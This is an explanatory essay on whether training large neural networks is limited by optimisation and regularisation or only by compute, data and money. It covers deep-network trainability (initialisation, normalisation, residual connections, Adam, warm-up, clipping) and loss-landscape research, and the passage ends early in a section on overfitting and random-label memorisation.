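# Are optimisation and regularisation solved for large neural networks?

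## What it would mean for optimisation and regularisation to be solved

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training uses example data to adjust these values until the network's outputs are close to the ones its developers want. For decades, two difficulties kept networks small. Large, deep networks often failed to train, and those that did train could fit their examples closely but still do badly on new data. The first is a problem of optimisation, which means adjusting the parameters to fit the training data. The second is a problem of regularisation, which covers everything in training that favours solutions that also work on new data, whether engineers add it deliberately or it arises as a side effect.

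Some researchers hold that modern methods have solved both optimisation and regularisation. If they are right, only computing power, data and money limit how large a network can become, and a forecaster who can estimate those has most of the information needed to estimate the size of future models. But "solved" can mean several things, and good evidence that the problems are solved in one sense is often no evidence that they are solved in another.

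### Training in outline

The networks in dispute are mostly large language models. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the model processes many passages and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how bad the prediction was. For a language model, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, so a probability of 100% gives a loss of zero and a probability of 5% gives a loss of about 3. Researchers call the average of this figure over many tokens the model's loss.

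Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient is a list with one number for every parameter, which gives how quickly the loss would rise if that parameter increased a little. Each training step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The factor η is the learning rate. If it is too low, training wastes computation on tiny steps, and if it is too high, the steps overshoot and the loss may climb. Hardly anyone uses the exact gradient, because computing it over the whole dataset at every step would take far too long. Engineers estimate it from a small sample of the data, called a batch, using a new batch for each step, so every step follows a slightly noisy direction. One full pass through the training data is an epoch. Researchers with small image collections used to train for a hundred epochs, but developers pretraining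 language models rarely repeat the text more than a few times.

The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into steps. Adam, the standard optimiser, scales each parameter's step by running averages of its past gradients. Its variant AdamW adds separate weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step.

Two quantities account for most of the cost of a training run: the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens the model trains on, D. Farhadi and Pratt (2026), in a lecture at the University of Washington, build up the cost by counting operations for a single parameter and a single piece of data. On the forward pass, when the network computes its prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, costs about twice as much, or four more operations. The total training compute C, in floating-point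 operations (FLOP), is therefore roughly

C ≈ 6ND

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a training budget of 6 × 1.75×10¹¹ × 3×10¹¹, or 3.15×10²³ FLOP, close to the 3.14×10²³ FLOP given in *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), an essay on how large AI models might become. If C is fixed, a developer who makes a network ten times larger can train it on only a tenth as many tokens.

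A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The hardware must store all the model's parameters, but only a fraction of them, the active parameters, are used for any one token. The N in the formula is the number of active parameters. A model with a trillion total parameters and 50 billion active ones takes about as much compute per token to train as an ordinary model with 50 billion, so whether models have "grown" can depend on which count is used.

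### Three sources of error

A low loss on the training data is only a means. Developers care about the test loss, which they measure on data that they kept out of training. Jeremy Bernstein, in a lecture on deep learning at MIT in the autumn of 2024, divided the problem into three questions. Does any setting of the parameters fit the training data? If one does, can training find it? And does the result do well on unseen data? Each question corresponds to one part of the final error, and the parts add up exactly:

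test loss = (lowest training loss the network could reach) + (training loss it did reach − that lowest value) + (test loss − training loss)

The first term is approximation error, which comes from what the network cannot represent. The second is optimisation error, the part of the training loss that a better search would have removed. The last is the generalisation gap, the additional loss on data outside the training set. Textbooks use slightly different definitions and often call the last term estimation error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on the limits of training AI systems towards an objective, names approximation, estimation and optimisation errors as the accepted reasons trained models never satisfy their objective perfectly.

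A developer can measure the training loss and the test loss, and so the gap between them, but nobody knows the lowest training loss that a network of a hundred billion parameters could have reached. When such a model predicts its training text poorly, developers can't tell from these measurements whether the network was too small or training stopped short of that minimum. Xiao (2024), in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, avoids this difficulty by splitting the test loss into only the gap and the training loss. The finer split matters here because "optimisation is solved" is a claim about how far the training loss is from its minimum, which no one can observe.

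Reducing one part of the error can also increase another. A bigger network can represent more, which lowers the first term, but a network big enough to memorise its examples may bring the training loss close to zero and leave almost all the error in the gap. This is overfitting, in which a network does better on the training data but worse on new data. Deliberate regularisation worsens the fit to the training data in order to improve performance on new data. Xiao trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, on the photograph collection ImageNet with and without a small penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation). Without the penalty, the network classified 85.6% of its training images and 70.3% of the test images correctly. With it, training accuracy fell to 80.7% and test accuracy rose to 76.4%.

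Language-model pretraining behaves differently because there is far more text than the model can memorise. In Xiao's runs the training and test losses stayed together even after the model had grown 500-fold and the compute 250,000-fold. With no gap to close, the penalty made almost no difference. A transformer (the standard language-model architecture) with 151 million parameters finished at a test loss of 2.980 without it and 2.975 with it. Separate weight decay brought the loss down to 2.952. These are single runs of a small model, and the improvement is modest, but it can hardly have come from less overfitting when there was almost none. Xiao concludes that weight decay in this setting is not acting as a regulariser in the usual sense. The same technique can therefore serve regularisation in one kind of training and optimisation in another. Pretraining on plentiful text has mostly avoided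 the old problem of regularisation, which leaves open whether anyone could handle that problem if it came back.

### How researchers have put the claim

The best-known statement comes from a 2014 talk by Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google and later a co-founder of OpenAI, at the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. He was presenting a neural network that translated between languages. Ten years later he showed the slides again at the same conference. According to a transcript, *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲* ("Ilya's latest talk at NeurIPS 2024"), he recounted the conclusion on the final slide as being that with a very big dataset and a very big neural network, "success is guaranteed". He described this as arguably the beginning of the scaling hypothesis.

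The reasoning behind the slide concerned what networks can represent. Guerzhoy and Zhang (2018) set it out in *Success is the only possible outcome*, a set of University of Toronto course slides adapted from Sutskever's. A biological neuron fires at most 100 times a second, and people solve simple perceptual tasks in a tenth of a second. The brain must therefore solve such tasks in about ten sequential steps, and a big network with ten layers should be able to do the same. If the analogy between the two kinds of neuron holds, this is a reason to think that good parameter values exist, but not that gradient descent will find them. Sutskever chose ten layers because of optimisation, since that was the depth his team knew how to train. Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions*, a report on early talks, notes that he and his Google colleague Jeff Dean alluded to having "recipes" for networks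 of that depth.

Guerzhoy and Zhang's version of the guarantee requires a large enough network, enough labelled examples and a large enough budget for graphics processors. Elsewhere in the same slides, they warn that a big network with too little data will overfit, and that deep networks learn automatically only "if you tune them right".

Sutskever put the point almost as strongly in August 2015, in conversation with Beyer, in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*. He said that if you train a very large and deep network on a lot of data, "you will almost necessarily succeed". For him, the primary question was whether the model can represent a good solution. If it can, what remains is to get the data and train. He didn't worry about overfitting because, with a lot of data, the training error will be close to the test error. His confidence about performance on new data therefore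 depended on having a lot of training data. When Beyer asked which theoretical problems remained open, Sutskever named the need for so much data as the huge one.

His confidence about optimisation had a different, empirical basis. Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015* reprints a podcast interview from the same year in which he called this part of the method "a little bit magic". The loss of a deep network is a complicated function with "no mathematical guarantees whatsoever" that gradient descent will succeed on it, but he said it is an empirical fact that it does. He recalled that in the mid-2000s most researchers believed that networks with ten hidden layers could not be trained, and that their experiments agreed, until it emerged that they had been setting the scale of the initial random weights carelessly. The anecdote supports optimism, since a barrier that looked fundamental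 was caused by a detail of set-up, but it also shows how much the method depends on such details. The evidence that gradient descent works comes from networks of the sizes people have tried, so expecting it to work on larger ones is an extrapolation.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern (2020), a pseudonymous writer on AI, discussed GPT-3, which was 117 times the size of its predecessor and had not run into the diminishing returns that many people expected. Gwern collected examples of what the essay calls the blessings of scale, in which bigger networks, with more data and compute and on harder problems, learn faster, learn better and train more stably. Simple optimisers such as Adam suffice for these networks, because complicated ones lose their advantage at large batch sizes. The strong scaling hypothesis goes further, holding that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they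 can simply train ever larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will follow. Under the weak version, which Gwern attributes to the laboratory DeepMind, researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece before each piece can scale.

The essay treats training methods as less settled than its reputation suggests. Its passage on the blessings of scale opens with "We don't know how to train NNs" (neural networks). It asks why larger models do not overfit, adds in brackets that they can, and treats the reasons as unresolved. Gwern's later *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* speculates that very large networks trained with very high learning rates and strong regularisation on small, carefully filtered datasets might generalise far better than present ones. This suggests that Gwern does not think training methods have reached their final form.

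In the 2024 MIT lecture, Bernstein reported that people in the industry regard approximation as more or less solved, because they use a big transformer for everything, and generalisation as more or less solved, because they collect so much data that everything generalises. He offered this "for the sake of argument" and said that the positions were probably slightly too extreme. That leaves optimisation to improve, and Bernstein showed why with networks of different widths. The learning rate that gives the lowest loss at a width of 32 is the wrong one at a width of 1,024, so an engineer who enlarges a network and keeps its settings may find that training stops working. He said that work since 2021 can stop the best learning rate from shifting with width, but he clearly did not think the subject was closed. His version of the claim therefore omits Sutskever's view that optimisation is solved.

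A more guarded version, closer to the daily work of training large models, is that engineers can reach smooth scaling but then have to maintain it. Training needs a working objective, suitable data, an architecture in which signals neither explode nor fade, an optimiser that keeps lowering the loss, and infrastructure to run everything on a great many chips, all at once. Engineers have eased these bottlenecks enough for loss to fall smoothly over many factors of ten in compute, but all of them remain and become more demanding at the next scale. For instance, a bug that leaks a trace of the answer into the model's input may do no visible harm in a small network, which lacks the capacity to learn to use it, but ruin the training of a large one. Gwern's examples are compatible with this version too, but it implies that a successful run at one size is only moderate evidence about a run ten times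 larger.

### Four readings of the claim

These statements do not all mean the same thing. The four labels below are not standard terms, and none of the people who made the statements divides the claim in quite this way.

On the stability reading, developers can train a network of any size they can afford without the run failing. This is a modest claim, because it requires only that the loss keep falling, and a stable run may still end at a mediocre loss. A loss spike, which is a sudden jump in the training loss, does not refute the claim if training recovers. Divergence is more serious because the loss rises and does not come back down without intervention. The strongest evidence against the stability reading would be an affordable run that diverges and that no known remedy rescues, particularly if such runs become more common as models grow. Such evidence may be scarce even if these failures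 are common, because companies have more reason to describe the models they finished than the ones they abandoned.

The efficiency reading, which is much more ambitious, is that current methods reach nearly the lowest loss possible with a given amount of compute and data. Nobody knows that lowest value, so no experiment can confirm the reading directly. An experiment can refute it by showing that another method reaches the same loss with clearly less compute, or a lower loss with the same compute and data. How much compute the method must save is a matter of judgement, but half would be enough and 2% would not.

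The comparison also has to be made at the right model size and against a well-tuned rival. Xiao describes several cases of what the paper calls scaling law crossover, in which one technique beats another in small models but loses to it in larger ones. A new optimiser that wins on a small network may therefore not win on the largest models, and an old one that does well in small tests may fall far short of what is possible at scale. Xiao also points out that at the largest scale developers can do only one training run, which leaves them nothing to compare it with.

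On the overfitting reading, adding parameters no longer makes results on new data worse. To test this, a researcher would fix the dataset, enlarge the network, readjust the regularisation for each size and measure the test loss. If the test loss rises with size despite the best available regularisation, that is evidence against the reading. A defender who replies that the larger network needed more data may well be right, but has conceded that adding parameters made results worse on the data available. Pretraining runs in which every token is fresh are weak evidence either way, because the worry about overfitting arose from training repeatedly on limited data, which these runs hardly test.

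"New data" in this reading means data of the same kind as the training data. A model can do well on such data and still handle unfamiliar tasks badly. Sutskever now stresses that weakness. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and that the field had left an age of scaling, from about 2020 to 2025, for a new age of research. His complaint was about how much data the models need and how poorly their skills carry over to other tasks, and comparing training loss with test loss would not settle it. He did not withdraw the observation that training and test error stay close when data are plentiful.

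The resource reading is the conclusion that people draw from the other three: only compute, data and money limit model size.

### From the readings to a limit on size

Written out, the argument works by elimination.

1. A developer who wants a larger network can be stopped by failed training, by methods that waste its compute and data, by overfitting, or by a shortage of compute, data or money. Nothing else stands in the way.
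2. Training does not fail at any affordable size (the stability reading).
3. Current methods waste little (the efficiency reading).
4. Extra parameters do not make results on new data worse (the overfitting reading).
5. Therefore only compute, data and money limit model size.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. The first premise, which is easy to overlook, leaves out the time it takes to build infrastructure, for example. In a talk at Stanford, excerpted in STVP's *The Future of Deep Learning* (2024), Sutskever explained that progress from GPT-1 to GPT-3 was so quick because companies already owned the data centres and only had to reassign them to a single training run. Larger runs need new infrastructure, which takes time to build even with enough money. The premise also treats training as one process, although developers now follow pretraining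 with other stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which the same methods may behave differently.

The third premise is stronger than the conclusion needs. If every developer wasted half of its compute at every network size, the efficiency reading would be false, and a better optimiser would help a developer as much as doubling its compute. But resources would still determine how large a network anyone could train. The resource reading becomes doubtful when the waste grows with the network, so that each further increase in size improves results less than the trend at smaller sizes predicted.

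Something similar holds for stability. Much of the disagreement is about whether training difficulties make larger networks more expensive to train or impossible to train. If one run in five fails at the very end and has to start again, the average cost rises by a quarter, which a forecaster can include in the estimate. If the failure rate climbs towards 100% as networks grow, no budget is large enough. Sutskever's "guaranteed" rules out both cases. Under the guarded version of the claim, the added cost will rise at each new scale, but how fast is left open.

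Forecasts of model size tend to assume that the problems of training larger models will be solved. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* combines budgets of 1 to 100 billion dollars with possible future prices of computation to estimate training runs of 10²⁸ to 10³⁴ FLOP. It then converts each amount of compute into a parameter count using a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts loss from parameters, data or compute. The essay assumes no significant improvement in methods over the next 20 to 50 years "beyond the work required to train larger models". It therefore includes the stability reading in its forecast by assuming that someone will do this work and that it will succeed.

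The resource reading would be in doubt if a developer had the compute, data and money for a larger network but held back because training it failed or produced a worse model. It would also be in doubt if two developers with equal resources built networks of very different sizes because only one knew how to train large ones. A company that keeps its model small because a large one costs too much to run for its customers is not a counterexample, since money is one of the listed resources.

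## How very deep networks became trainable

In 2014, Sutskever's team knew how to train networks with ten layers, a depth that had seemed out of reach less than a decade earlier. Glorot and Bengio (2010) write in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* that nobody appears to have trained deep networks successfully before 2006. Gradient descent became very slow and then seemed to stop while the networks still fit even their training data poorly, so the problem was optimisation rather than overfitting.

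Some researchers blamed local minima. A local minimum is a setting of the parameters from which every small change raises the loss, even though much better settings may exist elsewhere. If deep networks were full of bad local minima, they might never have become trainable. In 2006, researchers found that they could train deep networks by first training the layers one at a time on an auxiliary task, then training the whole network together. They called the first step pre-training, although it differs from the pretraining of a language model. Nobody was sure why this step was necessary.

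### A signal passing through fifty layers

Much of the explanation turned out to be arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple non-linear function, called the activation function. Suppose that every layer changes the size of the signal by the same factor. A signal that starts at size 1 then ends up as follows:

| Factor per layer | After 10 layers | After 50 layers |
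|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00098 | 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.0052 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 117 |
| 1.5 | 58 | 6.4 × 10⁸ |

If each layer multiplies the signal by 0.5, less than a millionth of a billionth of it remains after fifty layers, and if each multiplies it by 1.5, the signal grows about 640 million times. The gradient can shrink or grow in the same way, because the backward pass carries it from the output to the first layer through the same weights. When it shrinks (the vanishing gradient problem), the early layers' weights hardly change, and when it grows (the exploding gradient problem), one step can ruin them.

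In the 2015 interview that Interconnects reprints, Sutskever explained that training fails when the signal vanishes because gradient descent can only improve an existing relationship between input and output. If changes in the input make no noticeable difference to the output, gradient descent has no relationship to improve.

### Setting the initial weights

Training starts from random weights, and their spread determines the factor in the table. Glorot and Bengio worked this out for variance, the square of the typical size. If a layer has n inputs and its activation function is roughly linear near zero, then

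variance of output = n × Var(w) × variance of input

where Var(w) is the variance of the weights. The usual recipe drew each weight evenly from between −1/√n and 1/√n, which gives Var(w) = 1/(3n). Every layer therefore cut the variance to a third. Keeping the forward signal steady requires Var(w) = 1/n, with n the number of inputs, and keeping the gradient steady requires the same formula with the number of outputs. Glorot and Bengio compromised on

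Var(w) = 2 / (number of inputs + number of outputs)

In their networks, which had up to five hidden layers of 1,000 units, each layer reduced the variance to about 50% of its previous value under the old recipe and about 80% under the new one. After five layers, about 3% of the variance remains under the old recipe and 33% under the new one. After fifty layers, even the new recipe would leave only about 0.001%.

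The activation function also made deep networks hard to train. The sigmoid, then a common choice, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends, where it lets hardly any gradient through. Glorot and Bengio found that the outputs of the last hidden layer in their sigmoid networks fell to near zero early in training. In a network with four hidden layers, the outputs began to rise again after about 100 epochs, but in one with five they never did.

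Researchers increasingly replaced the sigmoid with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. On average, a ReLU discards half of the signal's squared size, so He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, compensated by doubling the variance of the weights to 2/n. Their 22-layer networks trained under either scheme, though learning began sooner with the new one. With 30 layers, training stalled completely under Glorot and Bengio's scheme but not under theirs. These results are consistent with the arithmetic, since losing half the variance at each layer shrinks the signal about 2,000-fold over 22 layers and about 33,000-fold over 30.

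Better initialisation helps when a network would otherwise fail to start training, but makes little difference when it would have trained anyway. On a 14-layer image classifier that trained with both initialisation schemes, the error rates were 33.9% and 33.8%.

### Curvature and the Hessian-free result

In a 2020 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever said he became convinced that deep networks could be trained when James Martens, then at the University of Toronto, trained a ten-layer network from scratch in 2010, without layer-by-layer pre-training. "I thought this is it," he recalled. From then on, his main doubt was whether anyone would have enough compute to train a network big enough to be convincing.

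Martens (2010), in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, blamed the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the parameters move. The loss can resemble a long, narrow valley with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently down. Gradient descent bounces from side to side if the learning rate is high, but if the rate is low, it moves along the floor so slowly that it appears to have reached a minimum. Newton's method avoids both problems by dividing the slope in each direction by the curvature in that direction, so it takes short steps across the valley and long ones along it.

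The obstacle is the size of the Hessian, the table that holds the curvature for every pair of parameters. For a network with a million parameters, it would have a trillion entries. Martens avoided building the table by calculating only its product with individual directions. Each product comes from the change in the gradient after a tiny move in that direction, which takes about one extra gradient calculation. Conjugate gradient, an established procedure, can assemble a good step from a series of these products.

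Martens tested the method on autoencoders, networks that reconstruct their input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. On images of synthetic curves, training error fell to 0.11, against 0.74 for layer-by-layer pre-training followed by ordinary fine-tuning. On handwritten digits, it fell from 2.31 to 1.64, but test error was slightly worse, at 2.78 against 2.72. Better optimisation had revealed overfitting, and test error remained worse until Martens added a penalty on large weights.

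Within three years the sophisticated method looked largely unnecessary. Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013), in *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*, went back to simple gradient descent with carefully scaled initial weights and momentum, which keeps a running velocity:

new velocity = μ × old velocity − η × gradient

new weights = old weights + new velocity

With the momentum coefficient μ close to 1, small pushes along the valley floor add up while pushes across it cancel. On the digits, plain gradient descent finished at a training error of 2.1, the best momentum setting at 0.73 and an improved Hessian-free method at 0.69. The team concluded that earlier attempts had probably failed because of poor initialisation, but the networks also did markedly worse when momentum was absent or badly tuned.

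### Normalisation

Good initial weights control the signal only at the start of training. Glorot and Bengio noted that their variance calculations stop applying once training begins, because the weights are no longer independent of the signals passing through them. Each layer may multiply the signal by a factor of 1 at first, but that factor can drift as the network trains.

Normalisation layers correct the drift in scale as the signal passes through the network. Batch normalisation, introduced in 2015, takes each unit's values over the current batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset. If the weights in the layer below grow by half, the division cancels the growth. Layer normalisation does the same using a single token's values within a layer, so the result doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. RMSNorm is a simpler version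 that skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. All three stop changes in scale from compounding across layers, but they don't ensure that the signal contains useful information.

### Residual connections

Initialisation and normalisation methods made it possible to train networks with dozens of layers, but adding layers could then increase the error. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), the same Microsoft team that had adapted initialisation to ReLUs, compared networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet. The 34-layer network had the higher error, 28.5% against 27.9%. It also did worse on the training images, so overfitting could not be the reason.

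The result is odd because the 34-layer network can represent everything the 18-layer one can. It could copy the smaller network's layers and have the other 16 pass their input through unchanged. Yet gradient descent did not find a solution as good as this, even with three times as many training steps.

The remedy was to make "pass the input through unchanged" the default. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output:

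y = x + F(x)

Here F is the block's ordinary layers. If a block isn't needed, training only has to push F towards zero. The x term also gives the gradient a direct route to earlier layers on the backward pass. These connections added no parameters and reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.0%, compared with 27.9% for an 18-layer network of the same kind.

The reason plain networks got worse with depth is less clear than many accounts suggest. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026), a thesis, attributes the problem to vanishing or exploding gradients. He et al. thought that unlikely because their plain networks used batch normalisation and they had checked that the gradients had healthy sizes. They guessed that deep plain networks improve exponentially slowly, and left the reason for future work. The evidence that residual connections help is therefore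 much stronger than the explanation of why they help.

On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images, a plain network with 110 layers had an error above 60%, while a residual one reached 6.4%. When He and colleagues trained a residual network with 1,202 layers, its training error was below 0.1%, but its test error was 7.9%, worse than the 110-layer residual network's. They attributed this to overfitting, since the network had 19.4 million parameters and they had used no strong regularisation. The problem at that depth was now regularisation rather than optimisation.

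Residual connections can also make the signal grow. If each of fifty blocks added a vector half the size of its input and in the same direction, the signal would again grow by a factor of 1.5 per block. Bernstein's MIT slides recommend scaling the blocks down as their number rises. If each of L blocks adds 1/L of the signal, the total growth is (1 + 1/L)^L, which is 2.69 for fifty blocks and never exceeds about 2.72 for any L.

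### Adam, warm-up and clipping

Unlike the methods so far, which change the network or its starting point, Adam changes the step. It deals with gradients whose sizes differ greatly between parameters. Cannell, a writer on AI and neuroscience, illustrates this difficulty in the online essay *Magna Alta Doctrina* with the function a × b × x, where a = 100, b = 0.0001 and x = 1. The gradient for a is 0.0001 and the gradient for b is 100, so gradient descent barely changes a but moves b very far from its current value.

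Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient g and one of its square. At step t:

m_t = β₁ m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) g_t

v_t = β₂ v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) g_t²

Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam corrects them:

m̂_t = m_t / (1 − β₁ᵗ)

v̂_t = v_t / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

It then updates the parameter θ:

θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε)

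Kingma and Ba suggested β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999, a learning rate η of 0.001 and an ε of 10⁻⁸, which prevents division by zero. Multiplying all of a parameter's gradients by 1,000 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by 1,000, so the step stays the same. In Cannell's example, both parameters would first move by about η. With the suggested settings, no step can exceed about 3.2η, and a step reaches that size only when a parameter whose gradient has always been zero suddenly receives a nonzero one. AdamW also subtracts ηλθ_{t−1} from the parameter, where λ sets the strength of the weight decay.

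Kingma and Ba's theoretical analysis covers only convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and have no bad local minima. They say the analysis does not apply to neural networks, where their evidence is experimental.

Warm-up means starting with a low learning rate and raising it over the first part of training. It addresses early instability, when the weights are still random and Adam's averages rest on only a few gradients. He and colleagues used a crude form of it for their 110-layer residual network, which was slow to start learning at a rate of 0.1. They trained at 0.01 for about 400 steps and then switched to 0.1. Without warm-up, the network took several epochs to start learning but reached similar accuracy, so here warm-up saved time but wasn't necessary for training to succeed. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) recommends a longer warm-up when engineers increase the batch size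 and learning rate together.

Gradient clipping guards against a single freak batch. Engineers choose a maximum length c for the gradient, treated as one long vector. If the actual length is greater, they shrink the whole gradient to fit:

clipped gradient = gradient × c / length of gradient

With a clipping threshold of c = 1, a gradient of length 50 is scaled down to length 1 and keeps its direction. Adam already limits individual steps, but without clipping, one enormous gradient would still distort its running averages. With β₂ = 0.999, the effect on v, the running average of squared gradients, takes roughly a thousand steps to fade. Clipping doesn't help when gradients vanish or when every gradient in a run is bad.

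### Why poor local minima matter less

None of these methods searches for a better local minimum once training has settled in a bad one, so they would have achieved little if bad local minima had been the main obstacle. Martens accepted that such minima exist but found that they were not a significant problem in practice. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues offered a reason in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014).

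A point where the gradient is zero is a local minimum only if the loss curves upwards in every direction. If some directions lead down, it is a saddle point and training can leave it. If we assume, as a simplification, that each direction is equally likely to curve either way, independently of the others, then a quarter of such points are minima when there are two directions. With 100 directions, the proportion is about 8 in 10³¹, and real networks have far more. Dauphin and colleagues drew on a more careful theory of random functions, which also predicts that such points almost always have many downward directions when their loss is high, while true local minima tend to have a loss close to the best possible.

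To see whether neural networks behave like these random functions, the team located zero-gradient points in small networks with one hidden layer, trained on shrunken images. Points with higher error had a larger share of downward directions, as the theory predicts. This is encouraging, but the networks were much smaller and simpler than a language model. Saddle points can still slow training, because the regions around them are nearly flat, and the slowdown can last long enough for training to look stuck.

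Other evidence suggests that the good solutions training finds lie in connected regions rather than at the bottom of isolated pits. Garipov and colleagues, in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018), took pairs of separately trained image classifiers and found paths between them, with as little as a single bend, along which the loss stayed almost constant. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) stresses that a straight line between two solutions usually crosses a region of high loss. Part of the reason is that the same network can be written in many ways, for example with its units in a different order. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues corrected for such differences in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) and found straight paths with little or no rise in loss between separately trained GPT-2 models.

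The connections are less dependable than these results may suggest. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, reported that earlier methods did not reliably connect separately trained networks, and offered a better one. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, proved that in sufficiently wide two-layer networks, the solutions allowed by a given optimiser's built-in constraints form one connected set. But the width the proof requires depends on how many ways the training examples can switch units on and off, and that number can grow as a high power of the number of examples. They also built a narrow network in which AdamW and Muon, a newer optimiser, reach perfect solutions with no low-loss path between them.

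However, Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, showed that ReLU networks with one hidden layer have infinitely many suboptimal local minima for almost all practical datasets. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (2019) shows that such minima also exist in networks of any depth and almost any width, for suitably chosen target outputs. These theorems rule out a general guarantee that every local minimum is good, but they do not show that training ends up in the bad ones, and experience suggests that it seldom does.

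Even at its most favourable, this evidence is about reaching a low training loss. It gives no estimate of how much less compute a better method would have used, so it offers almost no support to the efficiency reading. We also learn little about failed runs from paths between finished networks, because failed runs left no good solution to connect.

### Oversized networks as a parallel search

Cannell's more ambitious explanation for why large networks avoid bad minima is that they explore many candidate solutions at once. Merging the outputs of two copies of a network, each with different starting weights, gives one network, twice as wide, that explores two candidate solutions. Real networks are much larger than any one solution needs, so on this view training resembles many balls rolling downhill. The usual picture of gradient descent, with only one ball, would fit a network just big enough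 to hold the solution.

Depth reduces the computation needed for the search because candidates share intermediate results. Consider a network with ten layers of 1,024 units, each unit taking two inputs from the layer below. Writing out each top-layer unit's function separately would take about 1,000 operations, or roughly a million for all 1,024. The network needs only about 10,000 because each lower unit's result is used by many of the units above it.

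The argument gives a plausible reason why wide networks would be easier to train than narrow ones, but the essay does not test it. The candidates are also not independent, since they share weights and are all trained on the same loss. Nor does the argument fit well with He and colleagues' plain networks, whose training error rose when layers were added. Cannell partly allows for this by conceding that optimisation gets harder with depth.

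Cannell also describes gradient descent as unreliable. It is almost magical when it works, but "it can tragically fail just as mysteriously", and changing an innocuous-looking setting can make training explode. Cannell recalls serious bugs in home-made matrix code that training mostly compensated for, so the runs were stable but modestly less accurate than they should have been.

### What this establishes about stability

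Most of these methods are still used in 2026, but layer-by-layer pre-training, sigmoid hidden layers and Hessian-free optimisation have fallen out of use. Large language models use residual connections, with layer normalisation or RMSNorm instead of batch normalisation. Zhang and colleagues describe AdamW as the standard optimiser for large-scale training, though some developers have trained large language models with Muon. Published training recipes still routinely include scaled initial weights, warm-up and clipping, but the companies with the strongest models disclose little about their recipes.

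On the stability reading, depth by itself is no longer a barrier. But the history also supports the worry about extrapolating from the sizes people have tried, because remedies had limits that appeared only when someone built a deeper network. Glorot and Bengio's initialisation worked at 22 layers and stalled at 30, and batch normalisation kept gradients healthy in plain networks that still got worse with depth. Researchers found a fix each time, which is fair evidence that they will often find the next one.

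The 1,202-layer network was also tiny by current standards, with about one nine-thousandth of GPT-3's parameters. GPT-3 has only 96 layers. Language models have grown mainly by becoming wider and training on more data, and their developers worry more about loss spikes long after a run has started than about whether it will start.

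## Why more parameters stopped meaning more overfitting

Statisticians had long expected any model to overfit once it grew too large for its data, as happened with He and colleagues' 1,202-layer network. On the overfitting reading, this no longer happens.

The expectation comes from the bias-variance trade-off. Imagine drawing many training sets of the same size from the same source and training a model on each. If we measure error as the squared difference between prediction and truth, the average error on new data splits into three parts:

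expected test error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the distance between the models' average prediction and the truth. Variance is how widely the predictions scatter around that average, and noise is the randomness in the data that no model can predict. A straight line fitted to curved data has high bias because it can't follow the curve, but low variance because every sample gives nearly the same line. A polynomial with as many coefficients as there are data points passes through every point, including the noisy ones, and changes shape with each new sample. As models grow, test error should therefore fall until the added variance outweighs the reduction in bias, then rise, giving a U-shaped curve.

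Learning theory seemed to support the rising half of the U. Its central theorems bound the generalisation gap in terms of a model's capacity, which is roughly its ability to fit any labels. But *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that these theorems only guarantee good results when capacity is low, and do not prove that high capacity leads to bad results. Capacity is also not the same as the number of parameters. For example, the family of curves sin(αx) has only one parameter, α, but unlimited capacity. In neural networks, however, capacity tends to rise with the number of weights, so the usual advice was to keep networks small or regularise them heavily.

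### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested the capacity explanation in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They gave a random label to every training image in CIFAR-10 and in ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A picture of a frog might now be labelled "truck". They then trained standard image classifiers on the random labels, with the same settings used for the true labels. The random labels had nothing to do with the pictures, so a network could fit them only by memorising them.

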